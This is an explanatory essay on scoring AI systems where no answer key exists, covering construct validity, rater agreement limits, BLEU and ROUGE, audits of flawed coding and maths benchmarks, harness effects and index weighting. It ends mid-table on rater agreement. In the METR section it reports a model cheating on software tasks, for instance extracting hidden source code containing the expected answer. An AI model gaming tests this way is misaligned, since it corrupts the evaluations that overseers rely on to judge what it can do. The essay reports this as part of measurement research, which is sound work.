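# Evaluating advanced AI without an objective target: the limits of human and AI grading

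## What an objective target is, and three ways of lacking one

Evaluating an AI system means giving it a task and scoring the result. Sometimes an answer key or a test program determines the score. But much of what people now ask of AI, such as career advice, a literature review or a refusal at the right moment, has no answer key, so the score comes from a person's judgement or from another AI model used in place of that person. How much we can conclude from such a score depends a good deal on why there is no answer key, which can be for more than one reason.

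Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which then produce text in reply to a request. That text may be an essay, a computer program or a command to other software, so the same model can chat, write code and carry out tasks that take many steps.

People compare these models with benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. In a benchmark of five hundred school arithmetic problems, for example, the problems are the tasks, and the scoring rule gives a point for each answer that matches the key. The claim is the statement about the model that people want the score to support, here perhaps that the model can do school arithmetic. The term "claim" comes from educational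 testing. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American organisation that writes such tests, gives the example "The test taker can read at the second grade level." The claim can be false even when the scoring rule works perfectly, for instance because the model saw the problems during training. Whether a score is good evidence for its claim is a question of construct validity, and it arises for every benchmark.

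Claims about AI concern either capability, which is what a system can do and how well, or alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a narrower sense, in which a system is aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intended, even if it fails for lack of ability. The same reply recommending a wrong dose, word for word, could come from a capability problem, if the model lacks the necessary knowledge of pharmacology, or from an alignment problem, if it has that knowledge but recommends the wrong dose to please the user.

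A grader is whatever assigns the score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into programs, models and people. A program that compares strings or runs tests is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer in a form its author did not foresee. Human raters are slow and expensive, and developers calibrate the other graders against them. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output, can grade large amounts of free-form text, but it may give the same answer different scores on different occasions. Raters and AI judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models learn from material in their instructions, domain experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no questions per task, and a model solves a task only if an AI judge answers yes to every question.

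### Objective, agreed and precise

An objective target is a standard of success that people can check by a procedure whose result does not depend on who applies it. Educational testers have long used part of this idea. ETS calls scoring objective when a response receives the same score no matter who scores it. An objective target also requires the procedure to check the standard of success itself. Everyone who counts the words in a poem gets the same number, so the word count is an objective target for a client who ordered two hundred words. If the client ordered a good poem, the word count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, even when everyone's counts agree.

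*Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises benchmark builders to avoid tasks without an objective target. It recommends accepting only tasks that a program can check almost without error, and rejecting requests like "make this game more fun". This rule is sensible for building a clean benchmark, but if the whole field followed it strictly, researchers would learn a lot about how well AI does arithmetic and writes code, and very little about how well it gives advice.

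Raters can agree completely and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't make a score objective. For example, five raters checking a biography may all pass a wrong date of birth because they all remember the same wrong date. Disagreement does show that at least one rater is wrong, provided there is a true answer, so it limits how accurate the raters can be on average. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives this limit for tasks in which raters assign labels. In these tasks, we can observe how often raters agree with each other, but often not how often they match the true label. If one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the raters' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, where the average includes each rater's perfect agreement with itself. If every pair among five raters agrees on 80% of items,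 the average over all 25 pairings is 84%, and average accuracy can be at most about 92%. If they agree on everything, the limit is 100%, so even complete agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

Expert agreement is more useful for testing the task than for testing the answer. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. *Good Benchmarks* proposes a stricter test. If two experts each wrote a checking program from the task description, any answer that passed one program should pass the other. A task that fails these tests is probably ambiguous or too hard for the experts. Experts may still share a mistake about a task that is clear enough to pass.

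Precision is also separate from objectivity. If ten thousand people rate a poem out of five, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or a hundredth of a point. An average of 3.72 would be a precise measure of what those people thought, but it would still be a measure of opinion. A ten-question arithmetic test is objective but coarse. Its scores move in steps of ten percentage points, and ten other questions might have given a different result, which is why testers report a margin of error with an individual's score.

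### Costly truth, truth out of reach, and no single truth

A grader may lack an objective target because of *costly truth*, where a correct answer exists and somebody knows how to find it, but finding it for every item is too expensive. A laboratory can establish whether a molecule is toxic, but someone with fifty thousand molecules to label will probably rely on expert guesses for most of them. One can still pay to find the correct answers for a sample and check how often the cheaper grader is wrong.

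When the *truth is out of reach*, a correct answer exists but no available grader can establish it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which, among other things, people cannot practically verify a reference answer even when a model supplies one. There is then no trustworthy sample to compare with. Giving the same graders more time will not produce one, although a more capable grader might.

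Finally, there may be *no single truth*, because the goal is ambiguous or because people's values differ. A request to "make this shorter" leaves the length open, though one question to the person who asked would settle it. But two people asked whether a joke about religion is acceptable can understand the question in the same way, know the same facts and still answer differently. Even a simple task may have no single right answer. In a test Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the policy. It failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, but the airline might well agree that it should fail.

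When a question has no true answer, spending more money or using a better grader will not produce one, but people can set a standard to grade against. For example, a developer can write a policy on religious jokes and have raters check replies against it. This gives the raters something much closer to an objective target, but the score then measures compliance with the policy. People who dislike the policy have no reason to accept the score as a measure of whether the replies are acceptable.

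Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a related distinction with information theory. Let X be the request and Y the output that the user wants. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain that output is before one has read the request, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of the uncertainty the request removes. Their ratio,

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

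is a ceiling on the reliability of any model at the task, whatever its size. The shortfall has two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u.

Here δ_r is the resolvable gap, which more context, such as the rest of the codebase or another blood test, would close. No context closes the subjective gap, δ_u, because the right output depends on tastes with no fixed value. Arithmetic has neither gap, medical diagnosis has only the resolvable gap, and creative writing has a subjective gap.

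The subjective gap formalizes the case of no single truth fairly well. The resolvable gap concerns whether the *model* has enough information to answer, but an evaluator needs to know whether anyone can check the answer, so this gap does not correspond to truth that is hard to establish or out of reach. Majumdar counts formal proofs as fully verifiable, and under the definition a proof would qualify even if very few people could follow it. As evidence that ceilings differ, Majumdar cites benchmarks on which the leading models' scores have bunched together, near perfect in mathematics and mostly well below that in writing. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if graders of writing were noisy or never gave full marks.

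### Six examples

The addition problem 347 + 586 has an objective target. The answer is 933, and a program can check it with the same result no matter who runs it.

A software patch, a change meant to repair a fault in a program, comes close to having an objective target. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported faults in popular Python projects, runs the project's tests and passes a patch only if it fixes the failing ones without breaking any that worked before. Many differently written patches can pass, since the standard concerns what the program does. But the objective target is "passes these tests", and the people who write the tests can make mistakes. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work on computers, that found a task calling for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests look in one particular place. Tests can also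 be too lenient and pass a patch that breaks on an input nobody tried. Whether such an input exists is a question of fact, but answering it can take a lot of work. Whether the code is pleasant to maintain is partly a matter of taste, and Anthropic suggests giving an AI judge a rubric for code quality alongside the tests.

A medical answer can contain all three cases. OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench grades replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the five headings for these criteria: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether it could be indigestion. Whether the pain comes from the heart is a fact that an examination and some tests would usually settle. Whether a drug released last year is safe over thirty years may be a fact that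 nobody can establish yet, and a reply can earn credit for saying so under HealthBench's accuracy heading. How much room the reply should give to a rare and dangerous explanation depends on how one weighs a missed heart attack against needless alarm. Patients also differ in how blunt they want the reply to be.

Physicians agree only moderately on such criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, compared gradings on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each possible verdict. Physicians scored 0.681 against one another, and the AI judge GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians. This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for one more physician on this rubric, but not that its verdicts or the physicians' are correct. Because each score combines all the criteria, we also can't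 tell which disagreements come from factual mistakes and which from differences over emphasis.

When a proof is too hard for its readers to verify in full, they may still be able to check parts of it. Marro and colleagues point out that confirming that a 50-page proof is valid from end to end may be infeasible, while checking one step that somebody alleges to be wrong is often manageable. They use this difference to build a benchmark in which other models look for errors, a panel of AI judges rules on each alleged error, and people decide where the panel is split. An answer that survives counts as correct. They acknowledge that although a confirmed error proves an answer wrong, surviving scrutiny does not prove it right. If the proof were written in a formal language, a program could check every step, but someone would still have to make sure that the formal statement was the intended one.

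Almost no question about a poem's quality has a single true answer. A program can count a sonnet's lines and check most of its rhymes against a pronouncing dictionary, but a sonnet can pass both checks and still be dreadful. A critic can't show that a line is bad in the way a mathematician can show that a step is false. Marro and colleagues name subjective evaluation among the areas that lack the structure their method needs.

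Deciding whether a reply is harmless takes a value judgment as well as facts, even though "harmless" sounds more factual than "beautiful". Suppose a reply lists household cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. Anyone with a chemistry reference can check the list. Whether the reply will prevent more poisonings than it causes also has a true answer, but nobody can determine it from the reply alone, because it depends on who sees the list and what they do. Raters who agreed on that forecast could still disagree about how many prevented accidents would justify one deliberate poisoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for such disagreement, noting that alignment can refer to the values of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* simplifies its discussion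 by stipulating, in the sense described above, that the relevant intent is the developer's. This makes the question easier to grade, but the score then doesn't reflect the views of users who disagree with the developer.

### Scoring text by overlap

Before AI judges, researchers tried to score open-ended text by comparing it with human-written text. Two metrics for doing this, BLEU and ROUGE, give the same score no matter who runs them. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the short word sequences in a system's output also appear in human reference texts, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE adapts this to measure how much of the reference appears in the output. A common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and combines its share of the output with its share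 of the reference.

Suppose the message is an invitation to dinner on Friday and the reference reply is "Yes, what time should we come?" The reply "Sorry, Friday is impossible" is a good one, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. "No, what time should we come?" shares five words of six and makes little sense. This is less of a problem in translation, because the source sentence limits what a good translation can say. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) reports that BLEU can be a good metric for translation but does not correlate well with human judgement of image captions or dialogue.

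Overlap metrics agreed poorly with people's judgements of dialogue from early on. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found very weak correlation, if any, between people's judgements and BLEU-4, the version that counts matching sequences of up to four words. On a collection of technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric in the study correlated significantly with people's judgements. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) set an easier problem, ranking four sources of replies by quality, one of them human, and the overlap metrics could not reproduce people's ranking. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found strong negative correlations with human ratings, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.88 for BLEU-4, so more overlap went with lower ratings.

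Overlap metrics do not always give low scores to poor text. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) tested BLEU and ROUGE-L on descriptions of colours, and both gave middling to high scores to many descriptions regardless of quality. In earlier work that the paper cites, the metrics did give low scores to poor text and failed only to give high scores to good text.

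Reference answers are still used, but an AI judge now often compares meanings where BLEU compared words. When a reference answer exists, the judge in *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for data analysis, checks the output against it for accuracy, completeness and unsupported content. For open-ended research questions without one, the judge scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness instead. It would readily accept "Sorry, Friday is impossible", but without a reference it has nothing independent to compare the output with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that scores from AI judges, and from reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, remain proxies for the intended objective.

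## Why large language models have no accepted metric

Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks for large language models, but they have no accepted measure of how good a model is. People usually want to know whether a model is good at something broad, such as reasoning or programming. Researchers disagree about how to define these abilities and how far a score on a fixed set of tasks is evidence of them. Like BLEU, a benchmark with an answer key can give perfectly repeatable scores that are a poor guide to what people want to know.

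### From arithmetic problems to reasoning

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models by treating a benchmark as a chain of decisions. Its builders start with a construct, choose a task that should require it and a scoring rule, then use the scores to make a claim about the construct.

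Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Such a problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the scoring rule awards a point if the answer exactly matches the key, here 22. The benchmark's builders claim that such problems are useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of language models.

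The inference from a GSM8K score to a model's reasoning ability can fail at any step. A strict scoring rule might reject a correct answer written as "twenty-two" instead of "22". The task also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that plans the solution correctly but multiplies badly will look like a poor reasoner. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason, and Bean and colleagues would prefer to make the calculator part of the benchmark so that everyone tests under the same conditions. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because some models' training data included the original problems. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are less sure that it measures logical reasoning.

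Builders can offer several kinds of evidence that a test measures its construct. A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. A mathematics benchmark taken from AIME, an American school competition that doesn't allow calculators, falls short because its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand and so don't test the larger ones that language models struggle with. A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict later performance. For example, models that do well on a coding benchmark should go on to repair more faults when a company uses them.

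*Convergent validity* means that a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, as when two separately written sets of mathematics problems rank models similarly. *Discriminant validity* means that its scores do not correlate strongly with scores on tests of something else. If a reasoning benchmark requires answers in a strict data format, and its scores closely follow those on a test of formatting alone, the benchmark may mostly measure formatting ability.

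Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% presented some evidence for construct validity. The construct was defined in 78.2% of them, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as a typical case. Exact matching was the most common scoring rule, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, compared with 17.1% for AI judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others have little basis for deciding whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

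The typical benchmark in the review has an objective scoring rule, but it is often meant to measure a construct that people define in different ways. Exact matching cannot settle which definition is right, because it only compares the answer with the key.

The review also depended on judgement. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa. It equals 0 when reviewers agree no more often than if they had picked options at random, and 1 when they always agree. A score of 0.524 corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question and about 64% on a question with four options. Because the specialists agreed only moderately about what a paper did, the percentages above are best read as approximate. They also exclude many benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

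### Judgement behind objective scores

Some of the most closely watched benchmarks score answers by running a program, and in 2026 several of them turned out to contain serious mistakes.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 of these, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

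The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires details the problem description leaves open. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the fault but gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.

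The audited problems were ones that a strong model often failed, so we shouldn't apply the 59.4% flaw rate to the whole benchmark. The reviewers found flaws in about 82 problems. If they are right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, and there may be more among those they did not audit.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original patch, or exact wording from the problem description, for some of the problems. This makes it harder to correct scores for the flawed tests. A model that has memorized the original patch may name its function `get_annotation`, so it can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't memorized the patch would fail.

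OpenAI therefore advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in the year, it audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers' view of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

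By then the leading models' pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. On others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. The flaws can therefore raise or lower a score, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct it.

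Mathematics has the same difficulty, even though its answers are about as objective as a target gets. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point or none. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Everyone had applied the same scoring rule, but a large share of the problems had an error in the question or the reference answer.

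Experts who grade whole proofs instead of final answers don't need an answer key, but they do need a standard for which flaws to accept. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes expert graders who passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as a journal does when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were so close to the passing standard that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

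In these audits, the engineers and mathematicians could at least point to a specific test or error that other people could check. The builders of a benchmark for good advice would find it much harder to show that 42% of their answer key was wrong.

### One model, several scores

Even when the tasks and answer key are sound, evaluators must decide what counts as success and what conditions the model works under. In 2026, both decisions changed headline results by large factors.

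METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

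| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

More than one of these scoring rules is defensible. If the claim is about work the model completes within the task's rules, an attempt that breaks them is a failure. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems that it bypassed.

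The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate has an upper limit of 40 hours, and both of the other estimates exceed it. An interval calculated under one rule can't account for the effect of choosing a different rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Test conditions matter as much in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must explore without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people take. A harness, the software that connects a model to its task, controls what the model can remember between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider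 Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with those two features switched on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use, which is reasonable for claims about the product customers buy. ARC Prize has good reason to prefer identical conditions when comparing models from different companies, and it now publishes both scores with labels.

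Harness labels are easily lost when scores are reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the two scores differed in both model and harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap is still very large.

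Human scores also depend on the scoring rule. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true because a person can lose points by finishing a game slowly or by failing one that someone else can solve.

### Adding the tests together

If every test is doubtful, combining many of them into an index sometimes averages out their faults, but somebody still has to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts.

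Consider two imaginary models. Model A scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in software engineering, and Model B scores 80 and 78.

| | Mathematics | Software | Equal weights | Software counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Model B | 80 | 78 | 79.0 | 78.7 |

With equal weights, A is the better model. If software counts double, perhaps because most customers use the model to write code, B is better. Let w be the weight on mathematics and 1 − w the weight on software. A leads when

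90w + 70(1 − w) > 80w + 78(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 4/9, or about 44%. Nothing in the scores tells us on which side of 44% the weight should fall. Equal weighting is a choice too, and it depends on how many tests of each kind the index happens to include. If the builder adds a second mathematics test and gives all three tests equal weight, mathematics now counts for two thirds.

The ranking of real models also depends on which skills are tested. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. For someone choosing a programming assistant, the software scores are more useful than the overall ones.

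If one model scores at least as well as another on every test and better on some, it ranks higher in an index under any set of positive weights. This is often true of a new model compared with one from several years earlier, so an index can be quite reliable as a record of long-term progress but much less reliable for choosing between this month's leaders. Even when the weights don't matter, the ranking covers only the tests included in the index.

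### Passing tests and being useful

Someone who pays for a software patch usually wants it to do more than pass tests. The project's maintainers also have to read the code and work with it afterwards.

To measure the difference, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

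METR treated that 68% as a full score, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, which is a more serious failure of the tests.

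The maintainers' verdicts shouldn't be treated as ground truth, because they rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had accepted, although they rated the human patches on average as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. METR points out that the models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. An earlier METR comparison used METR staff as reviewers, one model and 18 tasks. The later study covers 95 tasks, most of them much smaller changes, so their results aren't directly comparable.

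The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR also looked at 31 that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that a large share of the hard problems have tests that reject correct work. However, OpenAI's engineers considered whether a test *could* reject a correct solution, while the maintainers considered whether it *had* rejected a patch they would accept. METR's sample is also small and comes from three of the twelve projects.

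Software can be acceptable to its maintainers and still never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less widespread, and compared how the two developers' output changed. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions).

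Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown by varying amounts since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not grown in any of them.

All of these quantities are objective counts, but the gains in programmer productivity from AI that they imply range from 180% to nothing. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from commits to releases by bottlenecks. A person still has to review code and manage a release, so writing code faster leaves more work waiting at those stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, so 0.25 implies that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human work.

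The lack of growth in use is harder to interpret. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The marketplace figures are overall trends, without the matched comparison used for the other estimates, and they exclude software that companies write for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Commits and test results still have some value as measurements. A manager who wants to know whether a tool speeds up coding can reasonably count commits, but it's a mistake to use that count to estimate how much more useful software the world will get.

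### When several imperfect tests support a claim

One could object that this standard is too high for any single test. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that we have many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. Each is flawed, but if we combine enough separate measurements, the errors should tend to cancel. Psychologists measure personality in much the same way, by combining many unreliable questions.

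The argument is sound if the errors are largely independent. Suppose that each of k tests measures the same ability with an error whose standard deviation is σ, and that the errors of any two tests have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the error in their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each test's error has a standard deviation σ of 10 points, the average of ten tests with independent errors has an error of about 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average is 7.4 points with ten tests and still 7.1 with a hundred. Adding tests of the same kind helps little once most of the remaining error is shared.

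Benchmarks for language models can share errors in many ways. Many take problems from public websites that developers also use for training, so a model may have seen the answers to several benchmarks. A harness that discards a model's reasoning will lower its scores on every long task. Developers may also train their models for the format that popular benchmarks use, which raises scores on all of them without an equal gain in ability.

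Tests can also correlate highly because of something other than the construct. Researchers have borrowed latent factor models from psychology to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many scores. Kearns finds that with language models the main factor is often little more than a proxy for size, the number of adjustable values in the model. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so a test of logic and a test of vocabulary will correlate even if they share no particular skill. This correlation is convergent evidence without discriminant evidence, so it doesn't show that either test measures reasoning.

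Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that separates a language model's size from its capabilities. Size affects a small number of capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach explained the scores more simply than ordinary factor models did, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method based on the relation between size and performance. This is evidence that the estimated capabilities do more than summarize the tests used to estimate them. But it predicted only other benchmark scores, so we would need further evidence to conclude that the estimated capabilities predict how well a language model does someone's job.

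Agreement between tests supports a claim best when the tests are likely to go wrong for different reasons and the claim is no more precise than their agreement. In the METR study of maintainers, test programs and human reviewers make rather different mistakes, and both show that coding models improved between 2024 and 2025, so we can be fairly confident of that improvement. But their estimates of how often the patches are good enough differ by 24 points, so they don't support an exact figure. They also don't settle how fast models are improving. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

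METR also relied on converging evidence when its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unusable. It looked at other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. If cheating or remembered answers had inflated those scores, the model's true ability would be even lower, and the conclusion would stand. A harness that limited the model's performance would be a bigger worry, because it could hide an ability that METR was trying to rule out.

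## What disagreement between human raters means

Physicians agree only moderately when they grade medical answers, and so did the specialists who reviewed benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues. Low agreement can be a sign of careless work, but careful raters can also disagree because they understood the instructions differently or care about different things.

Suppose a neighbour's dog barks all night, and a chatbot recommends a device that makes an unpleasant high-pitched sound whenever the dog barks. The reply's last line adds that a human sleeping pill would also work. Raters must label the reply safe or unsafe. A rater who skims past the last line and picks "safe" has made an error, and would probably change the rating on a second reading.

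Without the line about the pill, the item is ambiguous if the instructions don't specify whether harm to animals counts. A rater who picks "safe" may have assumed that only people count. If the instructions do specify that animals count, raters can still disagree about whether a quiet night justifies distressing a dog. Rereading won't settle that disagreement, because it is a difference in values.

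*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity that arises when instructions give too little context to work out what a speaker meant from ambiguity that arises when they rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Showing raters the rest of the conversation may supply the missing context, but a vague concept needs a definition.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) suggests using attention checks and an "exam set" of items with known answers to find raters who make many errors. The exam set works only if the answers really are known, because ambiguous items will also screen out careful raters who read the instructions differently from the person who wrote them.

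### What a majority vote can fix

Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and treat the majority's choice as the correct answer, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

Majority voting works well when raters' errors are independent. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But the raters have to be right more often than wrong. If each has only a 40% chance of noticing a subtle mistake, a majority of five will notice it about 32% of the time, so the vote does worse than one rater.

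Voting doesn't resolve ambiguity in the instructions. If 60% of raters assume that "safe" refers only to people, the majority label for the dog reply reflects the more common guess about what the instructions meant. Whoever wrote the instructions could have prevented the disagreement by specifying who "safe" refers to.

When raters disagree about values, a majority vote hides how many of them dissented. Suppose everyone in a population has read a reply carefully, and 55% find it acceptable while 45% don't. A panel of five drawn at random will label it acceptable about 59% of the time, so two such panels will give opposite labels nearly half the time. A panel of a thousand would almost always label it acceptable, which makes the label repeatable, but 45% of people would still find the reply unacceptable.

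Some widely used datasets have labels that other raters could not reproduce. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* reports a replication of nine highly cited evaluation datasets. In three of them, agreement between individual raters and the reliability of majority votes were both zero, so voting made no material difference. A smaller pilot with highly qualified raters found a significant improvement, which suggests that the choice of raters was part of the problem.

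### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. This share can be high just because one label is very common. Suppose two raters label 100 replies as follows.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

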